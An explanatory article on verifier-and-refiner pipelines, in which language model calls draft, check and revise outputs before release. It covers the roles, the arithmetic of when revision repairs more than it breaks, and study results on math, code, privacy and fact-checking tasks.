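# Verifier-and-refiner pipelines for checking and revising language model outputs before release

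## What is a verifier-and-refiner pipeline?

In a verifier-and-refiner pipeline, one language model call writes an answer, another checks it, and a third revises it based on the check, all before the answer reaches its reader. Developers use these pipelines for mathematical proofs, research reports, code, and messages that software sends on a person's behalf. The design is based on the idea that finding a fault in a finished text is easier than writing the text without faults, which is true for only some tasks.

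An email from *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models to respect confidences, shows how the parts work. An assistant program drafted it for a user named John, who is sending a contact, Sarah, a summary of a discussion about therapy methods. Most of the email describes two methods in general terms, but it then names a client, Emily, who has been practising mindfulness every day and now has fewer intrusive thoughts.

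Cheng and colleagues use the email to show an automatic grader what a leak looks like. They print no corrected version, so the following steps are an illustration. The verifier receives John's instruction and the draft. It might report that the message discloses that Emily is in therapy, names the treatment and describes the symptoms. A summary of methods needs none of these details, so the verifier requests changes. The refiner receives the instruction, the draft and the report. It cuts the passage about Emily and leaves a general remark that early results with the mindfulness method are encouraging. The verifier approves the new version, and the email is sent.

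A search for phone numbers or account details would have found nothing wrong with the draft. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the collection of test cases on which *PrivAct* builds, describes a privacy norm by five elements: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions under which it is shared. Changing any one of these can change the right verdict. For example, the same lines about Emily might be appropriate in a letter to a doctor who is also working on the case.

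### The roles and the loop

The generator writes the draft. The verifier judges it, and its report can include a verdict to accept or reject the draft and a written critique of its errors. The refiner uses that report to rewrite the draft. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines the roles by their inputs: the generator gets only the question, the verifier gets the question and the draft, and the refiner gets both of those and the critique.

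*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a verifier more narrowly, as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns either Reject or Pass. That verdict is enough to hold back a bad answer, but it doesn't identify the fault, so the refiner has to find it again.

Write x for the task, G for the generator, V for the verifier and F for the refiner. The loop then runs as follows.

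1. Draft: y₀ = G(x).
2. Check, in round r: (vᵣ, cᵣ) = V(x, yᵣ₋₁), where vᵣ is the verdict and cᵣ the critique.
3. Revise, if the verdict is reject: yᵣ = F(x, yᵣ₋₁, cᵣ).
4. Stop at the first acceptance, or after R rounds.

Each equals sign stands for a random draw, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe this loop in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, except that their generator also revises the output. John's email took one revision, since the verifier rejected y₀ and accepted y₁. Motwani and colleagues use a simpler, single-pass scheme in which the refiner always runs and nothing checks its output.

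Under this stopping rule, a run that uses all R rounds ends with a revision that no verifier has checked.

### How a run can end

If the verifier accepts the draft, the system releases it. If the verifier finds fixable problems, the refiner revises the draft and the verifier checks it again. Designers must decide whether the system withholds the answer or passes it to a person when the draft can't be fixed or reaches the limit on rounds.

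Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind, routes each solution according to how flawed it is. In the flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), a correct solution goes straight to the output, and one with small faults goes to a "reviser". A critically flawed solution goes back to the generator, which starts again from the problem.

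Aletheia can also return no answer. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it on ten research-level questions that had arisen in mathematicians' own work, and neither version answered four of them. In most of those runs, Aletheia either reported that it had found no solution or reached the time limit. In one, a final check rejected the candidate solution. Feng and colleagues consider this a strength because experts have little time to check proofs, and they suspect that many experts would give up some problem-solving power for greater accuracy.

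That final check was a separate prompt that classified each candidate as correct, fixable or wrong. It marked two candidates as fixable and revised them, but human experts later judged one of them critically flawed. A verifier's acceptance therefore does not establish that an output is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for AI-assisted research in economic theory, notes that when a verifier fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made were unsuccessful.

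People can step into the pipeline at different points. Shao and colleagues built their test cases with a small loop of this type. Automatic tests looked for faults, such as words like "confidential" that would give the answer away, and a failed test prompted a language model to repair the text. After two rounds, the researchers fixed any remaining faults by hand. In *Theorist Toolbox*, a person steps in earlier, treating each of the verifier's objections as a lead and sorting real errors from false alarms, such as mismatched conventions. The person can also make mistakes in this sorting, and the protocol's author did not measure how often.

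### What counts as a separate agent

Researchers often call each component an "agent", which can mean a separate model, a fine-tuned copy of a shared model, or a single model given different prompts. Microsoft says that in Critique, an option in Copilot's report-writing tool Researcher, a GPT model from OpenAI generates the report and a Claude model from Anthropic makes a second pass before delivery. Motwani and colleagues train three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each role. *PrivAct* uses the same prompt template for every role, changing only the words that assign the role, although Cheng and colleagues then train the verifier and the refiner separately.

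If a pipeline of three agents beats one model working alone, the possible explanations depend on what the agents are. If they are different models, the reviser may simply be the better writer. If they are fine-tuned copies of one model, the gain may come from the training. If they are one model under three prompts, with no fine-tuning, the gain can only come from the prompts, the extra calls and the second look at the output. A comparison that doesn't specify the kind of agent is therefore weak evidence about whether checking helped. The kind of agent also affects which errors survive. *Theorist Toolbox* warns that a flawed lemma shared by the proposer and the verifier would pass undetected. Shared errors would probably be more common when both are the same model.

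The names of the roles also vary. In Microsoft's tool, as gauravanand (2026) describes in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, the reviewing model examines the report and then writes an improved one, so it is both verifier and refiner. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a "reviewer" is a language model that judges a solution and decides whether it needs more work, while a "verifier" is a fixed tool outside the loop of agents. For mathematics, that tool checks proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can confirm every step. It determines whether the proof establishes the stated theorem, but the reviewer has to catch any misunderstanding of the problem. Both are verifiers in the broad sense, but they offer very different assurance. *Turing Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction in its survey of mathematical systems, two of which, Danus and Ansatz,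 accept intermediate claims on a language model's review alone.

### Neighbouring designs

Picking the best of several samples requires a generator and a judge but no refiner. The model might write eight answers, which the judge scores, and the system releases the top one unchanged, including any fault that all eight share. Majority voting requires no judge. The system samples several answers and returns the most common one, which works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but hardly at all for an email. Designers can combine these methods with a verifier-and-refiner pipeline. Motwani and colleagues, for example, run their pipeline three times on each question and take a majority vote over the final answers.

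In a debate, several models answer the same question and respond to one another's arguments, but none has the fixed job of checking or rewriting. Microsoft's Researcher has another parallel design, called Council, in which two models independently write complete reports and a third summarises for the user where the reports agree and differ. Neither report goes back for revision.

A filter that only blocks is a verifier without a refiner. It would have stopped John's email without producing a revised one. Some privacy systems instead check the information before drafting. In 1-2-3 Check, which Cheng and colleagues use for comparison, one agent extracts facts from the source material, another marks each as private or public, and a third writes the message from the public facts.

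### Terms for training and measurement

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular job, and this field uses three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good output, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. Its usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, Wu and Raghunathan reward a verifier when its verdict on a draft is correct.

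Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Researchers estimate it from repeated attempts, so a model that solves a problem in 4 of 32 tries has an estimated pass@1 of 12.5% on that problem. For a pipeline, one attempt is one whole run, however many calls it contains. Wu and Raghunathan allow up to 20 rounds, so a run can take 41 calls (one draft, 20 checks and 20 revisions). Such a run uses far more compute than a single call, so a fair comparison of their pass@1 would also give the single model more compute.

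### Origins

OpenAI published an early description of this division of labour in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about a text, judge whether an answer had flaws, write a critique, and revise the answer with or without a critique. One example question is about the setting of a story about a quiet king named Steve. The first answer is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game, and the revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft.

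The critiques were meant for people, and human labellers who saw them found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labellers working unaided. Saunders and colleagues also tested the quality of the critiques by having models use them to revise their answers, with mixed results. Only large models improved their answers this way. When each method used roughly the same amount of computing, revising from the best of several critiques did about as well as writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best looked stronger than either. The measurements were noisy, but they did not clearly show that critiques improved answers enough to justify the computing they used.

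Later that year, Welleck, Lu and colleagues split the work between a generator and a separately trained "corrector" in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022). They sampled many outputs for each task, scored them, and trained the corrector to turn worse outputs into better ones, favouring pairs that were similar but far apart in score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models answered by writing short programs, a small generator got 8.57% right alone and 21.26% with the corrector.

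When Welleck and colleagues applied the corrector only to programs already known to be wrong, the score rose by about three points to 24.22%. The difference came from problems where the corrector had broken a correct program. The generator alone had solved fewer than 9% of the problems, so the corrector was breaking roughly a third of its correct programs. The corrector was still well worth using because there were so many wrong programs to fix.

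*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no additional training. One model, with a separate prompt for each step, writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using all the earlier drafts and comments. It stops after four rounds, or earlier if its comments indicate that the draft is finished. Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

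Gains on individual tasks varied widely around that average. The largest came in tasks where success meant including a long list of required words or being preferred by a judge, often GPT-4 itself. On dialogue, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, the three models tested gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this failure to the checking step, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. Other researchers soon followed up on these results with CRITIC, a system that lets a model check its draft using outside tools, and with experiments in which models failed to correct their own reasoning unaided.

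## When does a second pass repair more than it breaks?

A round of checking and revision helps if it turns more wrong drafts into right ones than right drafts into wrong ones. The result depends on the accuracy of the drafts, p, the repair rate, g, and the breakage rate, h. A share 1 − p of the drafts is wrong, and the round repairs a fraction g of those. A share p is right, and the round breaks a fraction h of those. Accuracy after one round is therefore

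p₁ = p + (1 − p)g − ph.

The round helps only if (1 − p)g is larger than ph, which rearranges to p < g/(g + h).

Suppose a revision round repairs 30% of wrong drafts (g = 0.30) and breaks 4% of right ones (h = 0.04). If 70% of the drafts are right, the round gains 9 percentage points from repairs and loses 2.8 to breakage, so accuracy rises to 76.2%. If 95% are right, the same round gains 1.5 points and loses 3.8, so accuracy falls to 92.7%. The round breaks even when about 88% of the drafts are right (0.30/0.34).

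According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a second pass repairs more than it breaks when the repair rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the breakage rate, where p is the accuracy of the drafts. That means 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, even a perfect repair rate can't make up for a breakage rate above 1/19, or about 5%.

### Measured rates

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers and counted how many wrong answers they repaired and how many right answers they broke. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as did Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost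 1.1, because the smaller model started at about 17% accuracy and had far more wrong answers to repair than the larger one, which started at about 89%. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% of its wrong BoolQ answers but broke just 1.4% of its right ones, and it gained 1.7 points from a start of about 86%. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

A better checker can raise the repair rate without raising breakage much. *BiVerify* (2026) compares its method for correcting mathematical answers with two that use programs to check answers, on the same 543 right and 647 wrong drafts. BiVerify repaired 40.3% of the wrong drafts and broke 4.1% of the right ones, which raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. ProgCo, one of the program-based methods, repaired 9.4% and broke 3.7%. If these rates held as drafts improved, BiVerify would raise accuracy as long as fewer than about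 91% of the drafts were right, and ProgCo as long as fewer than about 72% were.

Accuracy before and after a round of revision is not enough to work out what share of wrong answers the round repaired or what share of right answers it broke. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 when it reviewed its own work on GSM8K. Reitich shows that GPT-4 could have repaired anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong answers, while breaking between 8 and 17 right ones. Finding the actual rates requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

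The formula also gives repairs and breakages equal weight. Zhang gives a more general version in which one breakage cancels λ repairs, which moves the break-even point to g/(g + λh). With the illustrative rates and λ = 3, the break-even point falls from 88% to 71%. For John's email, λ might be below 1, since leaving Emily's treatment in the message does more harm than cutting a harmless sentence.

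### Detection, repair, false alarms and damage

When the refiner runs only on drafts that the verifier rejects, each rate is a product of two others:

- g = d × s, where d is the share of wrong drafts that the verifier flags and s is the share of those that the refiner puts right.
- h = f × m, where f is the share of right drafts that the verifier flags by mistake and m is the share of those that the refiner damages.

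The illustrative rates could come from a verifier that catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct drafts, and a refiner that fixes 60% of the caught errors and damages 40% of the wrongly flagged drafts.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split between detection and repair for a system that checks chemical claims against databases and gives the model the correct value when a check fails. Depending on the type of claim, the model repaired 80–97% of flagged errors, but the system detected anywhere from 19% to 94% of errors during the runs. For molecular formulas, the detection rate of 82% and repair rate of 97% predicted a drop in the error rate from 22% to 4.5%, and the observed rate fell to 4%. For formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the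 system caught only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged an answer when repeated samples from the model disagreed. This raised detection of formation-energy errors to 94–95% but did not improve accuracy. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the new detector also flagged 94% of the right answers. It did not supply correct values, so the model had to guess again, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were right.

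Even when a verifier reliably flags wrong answers, the refiner may fail to correct most of them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told whether their answers to four-option questions were right, but not which option was correct. This raised accuracy over unaided reflection by 1.1 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its errors on average, so a modest repair rate on such questions is weak evidence that the model understood its mistake.

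The products for g and h no longer hold if the refiner also rewrites drafts that the verifier accepted, as it can in the single-pass scheme of Motwani and colleagues. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, while GPT-3.5 detected 82% and corrected 27%. Claude probably solved some problems afresh without noticing what had been wrong. If the refiner always runs, g needs an extra term for the unflagged errors it repairs, and h needs one for the unflagged correct drafts it damages.

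### Repeated rounds

If g and h stay constant and every answer goes through every round, accuracy after t rounds is

pₜ = L + (1 − g − h)ᵗ(p − L), where L = g/(g + h).

The break-even point is therefore also the limit that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds. With the illustrative rates, each round closes 34% of the gap between current accuracy and 88%. Drafts that start at 70% go to 76.2%, 80.3% and 83.0% over three rounds, and those that start at 95% go to 92.7%, 91.2% and 90.2%. A loop that stops at the first acceptance behaves differently because any error the verifier misses gets no further revision.

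Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve using two measures from their earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. If the verifier is perfect, h is zero and the limit is 100%. When the revision prompt was "Are you sure?", the limit on GSM8K was below the starting accuracy, so further rounds made the answers worse.

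*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-state model to decide which questions should get more rounds. It continues if the estimated chance of a right first answer is below L plus a margin for modelling error. The margin allows more rounds even just above L, where the basic formula predicts a loss. For one model on five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted limits were off by 2.88% on average. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict g and h for each question, but those estimates were so unstable that they used averages for each dataset instead.

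Reitich tests whether rates measured on one step or set of tasks can predict the rates on another. In a chain of two different steps, multiplying the measured rates predicted the average well on the same problems, but the errors were larger for some groups of problems. Liu and Meng independently derived the same accounting and break-even rule for repeated self-revision.

These works share the arithmetic but use different names for the rates and put them to different uses.

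| Work | Name for repair rate | Name for breakage rate | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Critique score | 1 − confidence level | Predicting accuracy over many rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | b | a | Choosing which questions get more rounds |
| Reitich | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Auditing one step and testing whether its rates transfer |
| Zhang | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Choosing whether to revise |
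| Polat and colleagues | Detection recall × repair success | False-positive rate × regeneration-break rate | Finding the weaker stage |

### Why real rates change

Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B when they repeated the question each round and showed the model only its latest answer. In other settings the repair rate should fall, because the easiest errors are repaired first. Suppose that half of 100 wrong drafts have a 60% chance of repair and the rest cannot be repaired. The first round repairs 30 of the 100. The second repairs about 12 of the remaining 70, so the repair rate drops from 30% to 17% even though no draft has become harder to repair.

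*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total gain. Among programs that never recovered, the model returned the same code for ten attempts in about 38% of cases when it was given only a critique, and in about 49% when it was given the full history. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors persisted. Models trained to reason at length kept improving over the rounds, while the others levelled off early.

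The rates also depend on what the refiner receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise its answers to 500 arithmetic problems after seeing worked solutions from Mistral, a much weaker model on those problems. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate experiment, Llama revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the program and 100 when it also received material from Mistral.

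### A test on one small model

Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a personal computer. They tested it on 500 GSM8K problems and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks with automatic tests. In their two-call method, the first call writes a draft and the second checks it and gives a final answer.

On HumanEval, the first call got 156 programs right and 8 wrong. The second call fixed 4 of the wrong programs (50%) and broke 51 of the right ones (32.7%), so accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. At those rates, a second pass improves accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of the drafts are right. Even if the second call had fixed all 8 wrong programs, accuracy would have been only 69%.

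The formula must reproduce this result because it only restates the counts. Using rates from one task to predict another is a harder test. On GSM8K, the same two-call method fixed 5 answers and broke 1, a repair rate of 6.8% and a breakage rate of 0.2%. Those rates would have predicted a gain on HumanEval from 95.1% to 95.2%. That prediction is almost 29 points too high, so a developer who had measured the rates only on mathematics would have had no warning of the drop.

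Prajapati and Mohite traced most of the damage to an instruction in the second prompt to always present the final function in a code block. The model responded by rewriting programs that already worked. They tested this by varying the prompt and adding a gate, a rule that skips the second call when the draft contains a complete code block:

- **No gate, no forced rewrite:** the second call fixed 2 programs and broke none, for 96.3%.
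- **Gate and a cautious prompt:** the gate skipped 163 programs and the second call left the other one alone, for 95.1%.
- **Gate and forced rewrite:** the gate again skipped 163 programs and the second call broke the other one, for 94.5%.

The last result implies that the only program the gate sent for revision was already correct, so the gate missed all 8 wrong ones. It prevented damage only because it blocked almost all revision. The best variant only matched the 96.3% scored by a single direct call with a different prompt. Two repairs are too few to show that the second call was worth running.

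On GSM8K, the two-call method scored 86.2%, against 75.0% for the direct call, but its first call alone scored 85.4%. The second call therefore added 0.8 points, and the other 10.4 came before any checking. Zhang's results also suggest that the first prompt can matter a lot, since Qwen2.5-7B began at only 21.7% on GSM8K there.

The study also tested Parishad, a pipeline with five roles. One call restates the task, and others plan, solve, check and judge. Prajapati and Mohite ran it with the roles exchanging JSON, a structured data format, and again with plain text.

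| Method | GSM8K accuracy | HumanEval accuracy | Average tokens, GSM8K / HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 / 466 |
| Two calls, original prompt | 86.2% | 66.5% | 416 / 1,260 |
| Two calls, gate and cautious prompt | Not tested | 95.1% | – / 453 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 / 3,881 |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 / 9,726 |

The model produced malformed JSON 30–40% of the time, and the system passed the fragments to the next role. Plain text avoided this problem, but Prajapati and Mohite also rewrote the role prompts, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The JSON scores also come from smaller samples of 200 GSM8K and 50 HumanEval problems. Even with plain text, the five-role pipeline used over seven times as many tokens on GSM8K as the two-call method and scored lower.

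The study covers one small model, compressed to run locally, and two benchmarks. Prajapati and Mohite recommend self-refinement when direct accuracy is below 85% and expect no benefit above 90%. Those cut-offs may suit their setup, but they aren't universal, because the formula's break-even point depends on g and h.

### What strong drafts need

As a generator improves, the pipeline has fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct ones it could damage. If 95% of drafts are correct and the repair rate is 30%, the breakage rate must stay below 1.6% for the second pass to repair more drafts than it breaks. If the refiner damages 40% of the correct drafts it receives, the verifier can wrongly flag no more than about 4% of correct drafts. If the refiner damages only 10%, the limit rises to about 16%. A pipeline with a strong generator therefore needs a verifier with few false alarms, which training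 may provide, and a refiner that is allowed to return the text unchanged.

The wording of the request affects how often a model gives up a right answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban et al. (2023) challenged ten models on their answers to classification tasks, and all ten lost accuracy on average. The models abandoned 21.4% of their right answers when asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 54.4% when the challenge began "I don't think so". Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ across 11 models, and every prompt lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, while prompts that pushed the model to switch broke more answers than they repaired.

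Too much caution also removes the benefit of a second pass. In one prompt, Zhang told the model to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. OLMo-3-7B then neither repaired nor broke any answers on GSM8K, so it had 533 right both before and after revision.

A pipeline can also decide draft by draft whether to revise, as the method ART does. Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these gains as exploratory because it cannot be confirmed from the surviving records that every classifier faced fresh test questions. The classifiers also missed large gains. On a set of questions about cause and correlation, selective revision left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, while revising every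 answer would have brought it to 83.7%.

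## What should the verifier check, and what should it report?

The verifier's verdicts determine which drafts the refiner works on, and its report affects how many of the bad drafts the refiner can fix. Designers therefore have to choose what evidence the verifier uses and how much it reports.

### From a bare verdict to a suggested fix

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier for questions that require combining facts from several passages. One question asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator first placed Lake Eden in New York, apparently because one passage describes a place there called Eden. Another passage states that Lake Eden is in Alberta, Canada. The verifier labelled the step contradictory, identified the passage it conflicted with, and returned an instruction to place the lake in Alberta. SAFE has no separate refiner, so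 the generator revises its own steps.

The table splits that report into its parts and adds an invented score for comparison.

| Form of report | For the Lake Eden step | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Reject | Another attempt |
| Score | 0.2 out of 1 | Ranking drafts, or adjusting how strict the verifier is |
| Located error | The first step is wrong | Keeping the text before the error and reworking the rest |
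| Critique | The step conflicts with the passage on Lake Eden | Looking up the right fact, or rejecting a mistaken objection |
| Suggested fix | Place Lake Eden in Alberta | Making the correction directly |

If the verifier reports only a verdict, without reasons, the refiner can do little more than try again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found only modest gains from trying again. The refiner also can't recognise a false alarm, because it has no stated objection to check.

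A score is mainly useful to the system around the refiner, which can use it to compare drafts or set a pass mark. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes verifiers that only give scores as lightweight but narrow in the subjects they cover. Verifiers that write critiques are easier to interpret and adapt.

Locating the error helps because models are often better at correcting a mistake than at finding it. Tyen and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024, and Kwon and colleagues cite it as a reason to use a separate verifier. Training a verifier to locate errors requires a label for every step, and writing those labels by hand is slow. According to V and colleagues, many developers instead count a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. This can mark a sound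 step as wrong when the model fails to reach the answer from it, or a flawed step as correct when the model recovers from the error.

Kwon and colleagues measured how much the critique and the suggested fix each contribute. They compared reports that only explained the error ("diagnosis"), reports that only stated what to do next ("guidance"), and reports with both. For each type of report, they measured average accuracy on three sets of questions.

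| Generator | No verifier | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

Guidance helped more than diagnosis for every generator, and adding diagnosis to guidance gained at most 0.7 points. But guidance can contain the answer to the step, as it did for Lake Eden. The five generators in the main experiment started between 66.6% and 80.7%, and all finished between 84.3% and 86.3%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from the verification and not from any particular generator. The same pattern would appear if the verifier were supplying much of the content, in which case how well it read the passages would limit the whole system's accuracy.

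When a suggested fix is wrong, it also does more harm than a bare verdict. Another question asked for the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city, which is Tucson. The passages gave the figure, 7,531. A generator checking its own work confused Tucson with Phoenix and suggested finding the population of Phoenix. The passages didn't include that number, so it next suggested using external sources, and the model answered 10,611. A refiner that can see the critique and the evidence has some chance of rejecting such advice. This is a reason to include the diagnosis, even though it added little on average.

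### Judging without outside evidence

A generator that rereads its own draft with no new information is the least independent verifier. When one generator checked its own Lake Eden step, it approved it and cited the passage about the wrong place. Across the five generators in SAFE, self-checking lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%.

A verifier can get more from a model's judgment by asking it several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, wrote prompts for 20 checkers, each run on one of two inexpensive models. Each checker uses a set method, such as going through the answer step by step, to judge one aspect of it, such as its logic or arithmetic. It then votes True or False, and the system counts the True votes. Lifshitz and colleagues chose a subset of the checkers for each subject by testing them on separate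 questions.

In one example, five checkers reviewed a wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem, and three found the mistake. The fourth missed it because it gave a yes-or-no answer without working through the solution. The fifth was assigned to check unit conversions, and since the problem had no units, it found no errors and approved. That approval was reasonable for such a narrow check, but the system counted it as a vote for the whole solution.

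The method picks the best of several drafts without rewriting any of them. With 16 drafts per problem from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it scored 66.0% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.7% for a single attempt, 59.0% for majority voting, and 61.7% for a trained scoring model. With GPT-4o as the generator, however, it scored 76.3%, below both majority voting (77.3%) and the scoring model (80.7%).

The variety of the checkers may matter less than their number. Lifshitz and colleagues also compared a varied set of checkers with the single best checker, run repeatedly to give the same number of votes. The varied set did better in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored only 0.4 to 2.3 points higher. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its results ranged from 8 points better to 6 points worse, but that test had only 100 questions.

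A pipeline could pass each failed check to the refiner as a separate item to fix. It would then need a rule for how many objections block release, which a system that only ranks drafts doesn't need. Suppose five checkers each wrongly flag 5% of good drafts, independently. If any one objection blocks release, the system holds back about 23% of good drafts. If it takes three objections to block release, the system holds back about 0.1%, but it also releases any draft with a fault that only one checker can detect. For John's email, a privacy checker should probably be able to block release alone, while a style checker should not.

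### Search and code tools

Tools can supply evidence that the generator did not have when it wrote the draft. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave models a search engine for factual questions and a program interpreter for mathematics. After drafting an answer to a factual question, the model writes search queries and reads up to 400 characters from the top result. It then critiques the answer in response to the prompt "What's the problem with the above answer?" and corrects it, for up to three rounds.

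Search accounted for most of the improvement on factual questions. CRITIC raised ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 7.7 points across three sets of questions. When the model had to make up the evidence instead of searching for it, the gain fell to 2.3 points. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and none without it.

The tool mattered less in mathematics. ChatGPT's score on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could run its programs and to 77.0% when it could not. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% whether or not it could run them. A likely explanation is that running a program exposes crashes and odd results, but a program that solves a misread problem still runs normally. Outside evidence helps only if it can reveal the kind of error the generator makes.

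Gou and colleagues also tested a version that corrected only the answers already known to be wrong. This raised ChatGPT's average gain on factual questions from 7.7 to 12.4 points. Even with useful evidence, the original system was losing nearly five points by misjudging which answers to change.

### Checking each step against documents

SAFE checks each step before the generator writes the next one, whereas CRITIC checks a finished answer, in which an early mistake may have affected everything after it. SAFE requires every factual step to state a single relation between two things, such as "Lake Eden is located in Alberta", so that the verifier can compare it with the passages. In the tests, 59% of the errors SAFE detected were in the first three steps.

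The verifier sorts errors into four categories:

- **Procedural:** the step repeats earlier work, goes off topic, adds nothing, or continues after the answer is established.
- **Attribution:** the passages do not support the step or they contradict it, or the step overlooks relevant information or skips a necessary link.
- **Logical:** the conclusion does not follow from the facts already established.
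- **Final answer:** the answer is missing from the chain of reasoning or does not follow from it.

The verifier checks for procedural errors first, and these made up 64.1% of the errors it detected. Most of its interventions therefore addressed the reasoning process rather than false facts. The other categories still mattered, since accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.6 points, depending on the generator, when Kwon and colleagues removed attribution errors from the training data.

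To train the verifier, Kwon and colleagues started with correct chains of reasoning and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, insert about 7,600 errors and label each with its position, category, diagnosis and guidance. The resulting verifier still made recurring mistakes, such as confusing similar names and mishandling comparisons of numbers. When the researchers added 848 hard cases based on these failures, average accuracy rose from 82.7% to 85.6%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.1 points and Qwen2.5 14B only 0.4. Such a large average gain from so few examples suggests that the inserted errors differed from those that generators make in practice.

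With the full training data, SAFE scored 85.6%, about nine points higher than no verification and ten points higher than self-checking. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate verifier, because SAFE's verifier had special training and the self-checking models did not. The gains were smaller for stronger generators. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, on 300 questions each.

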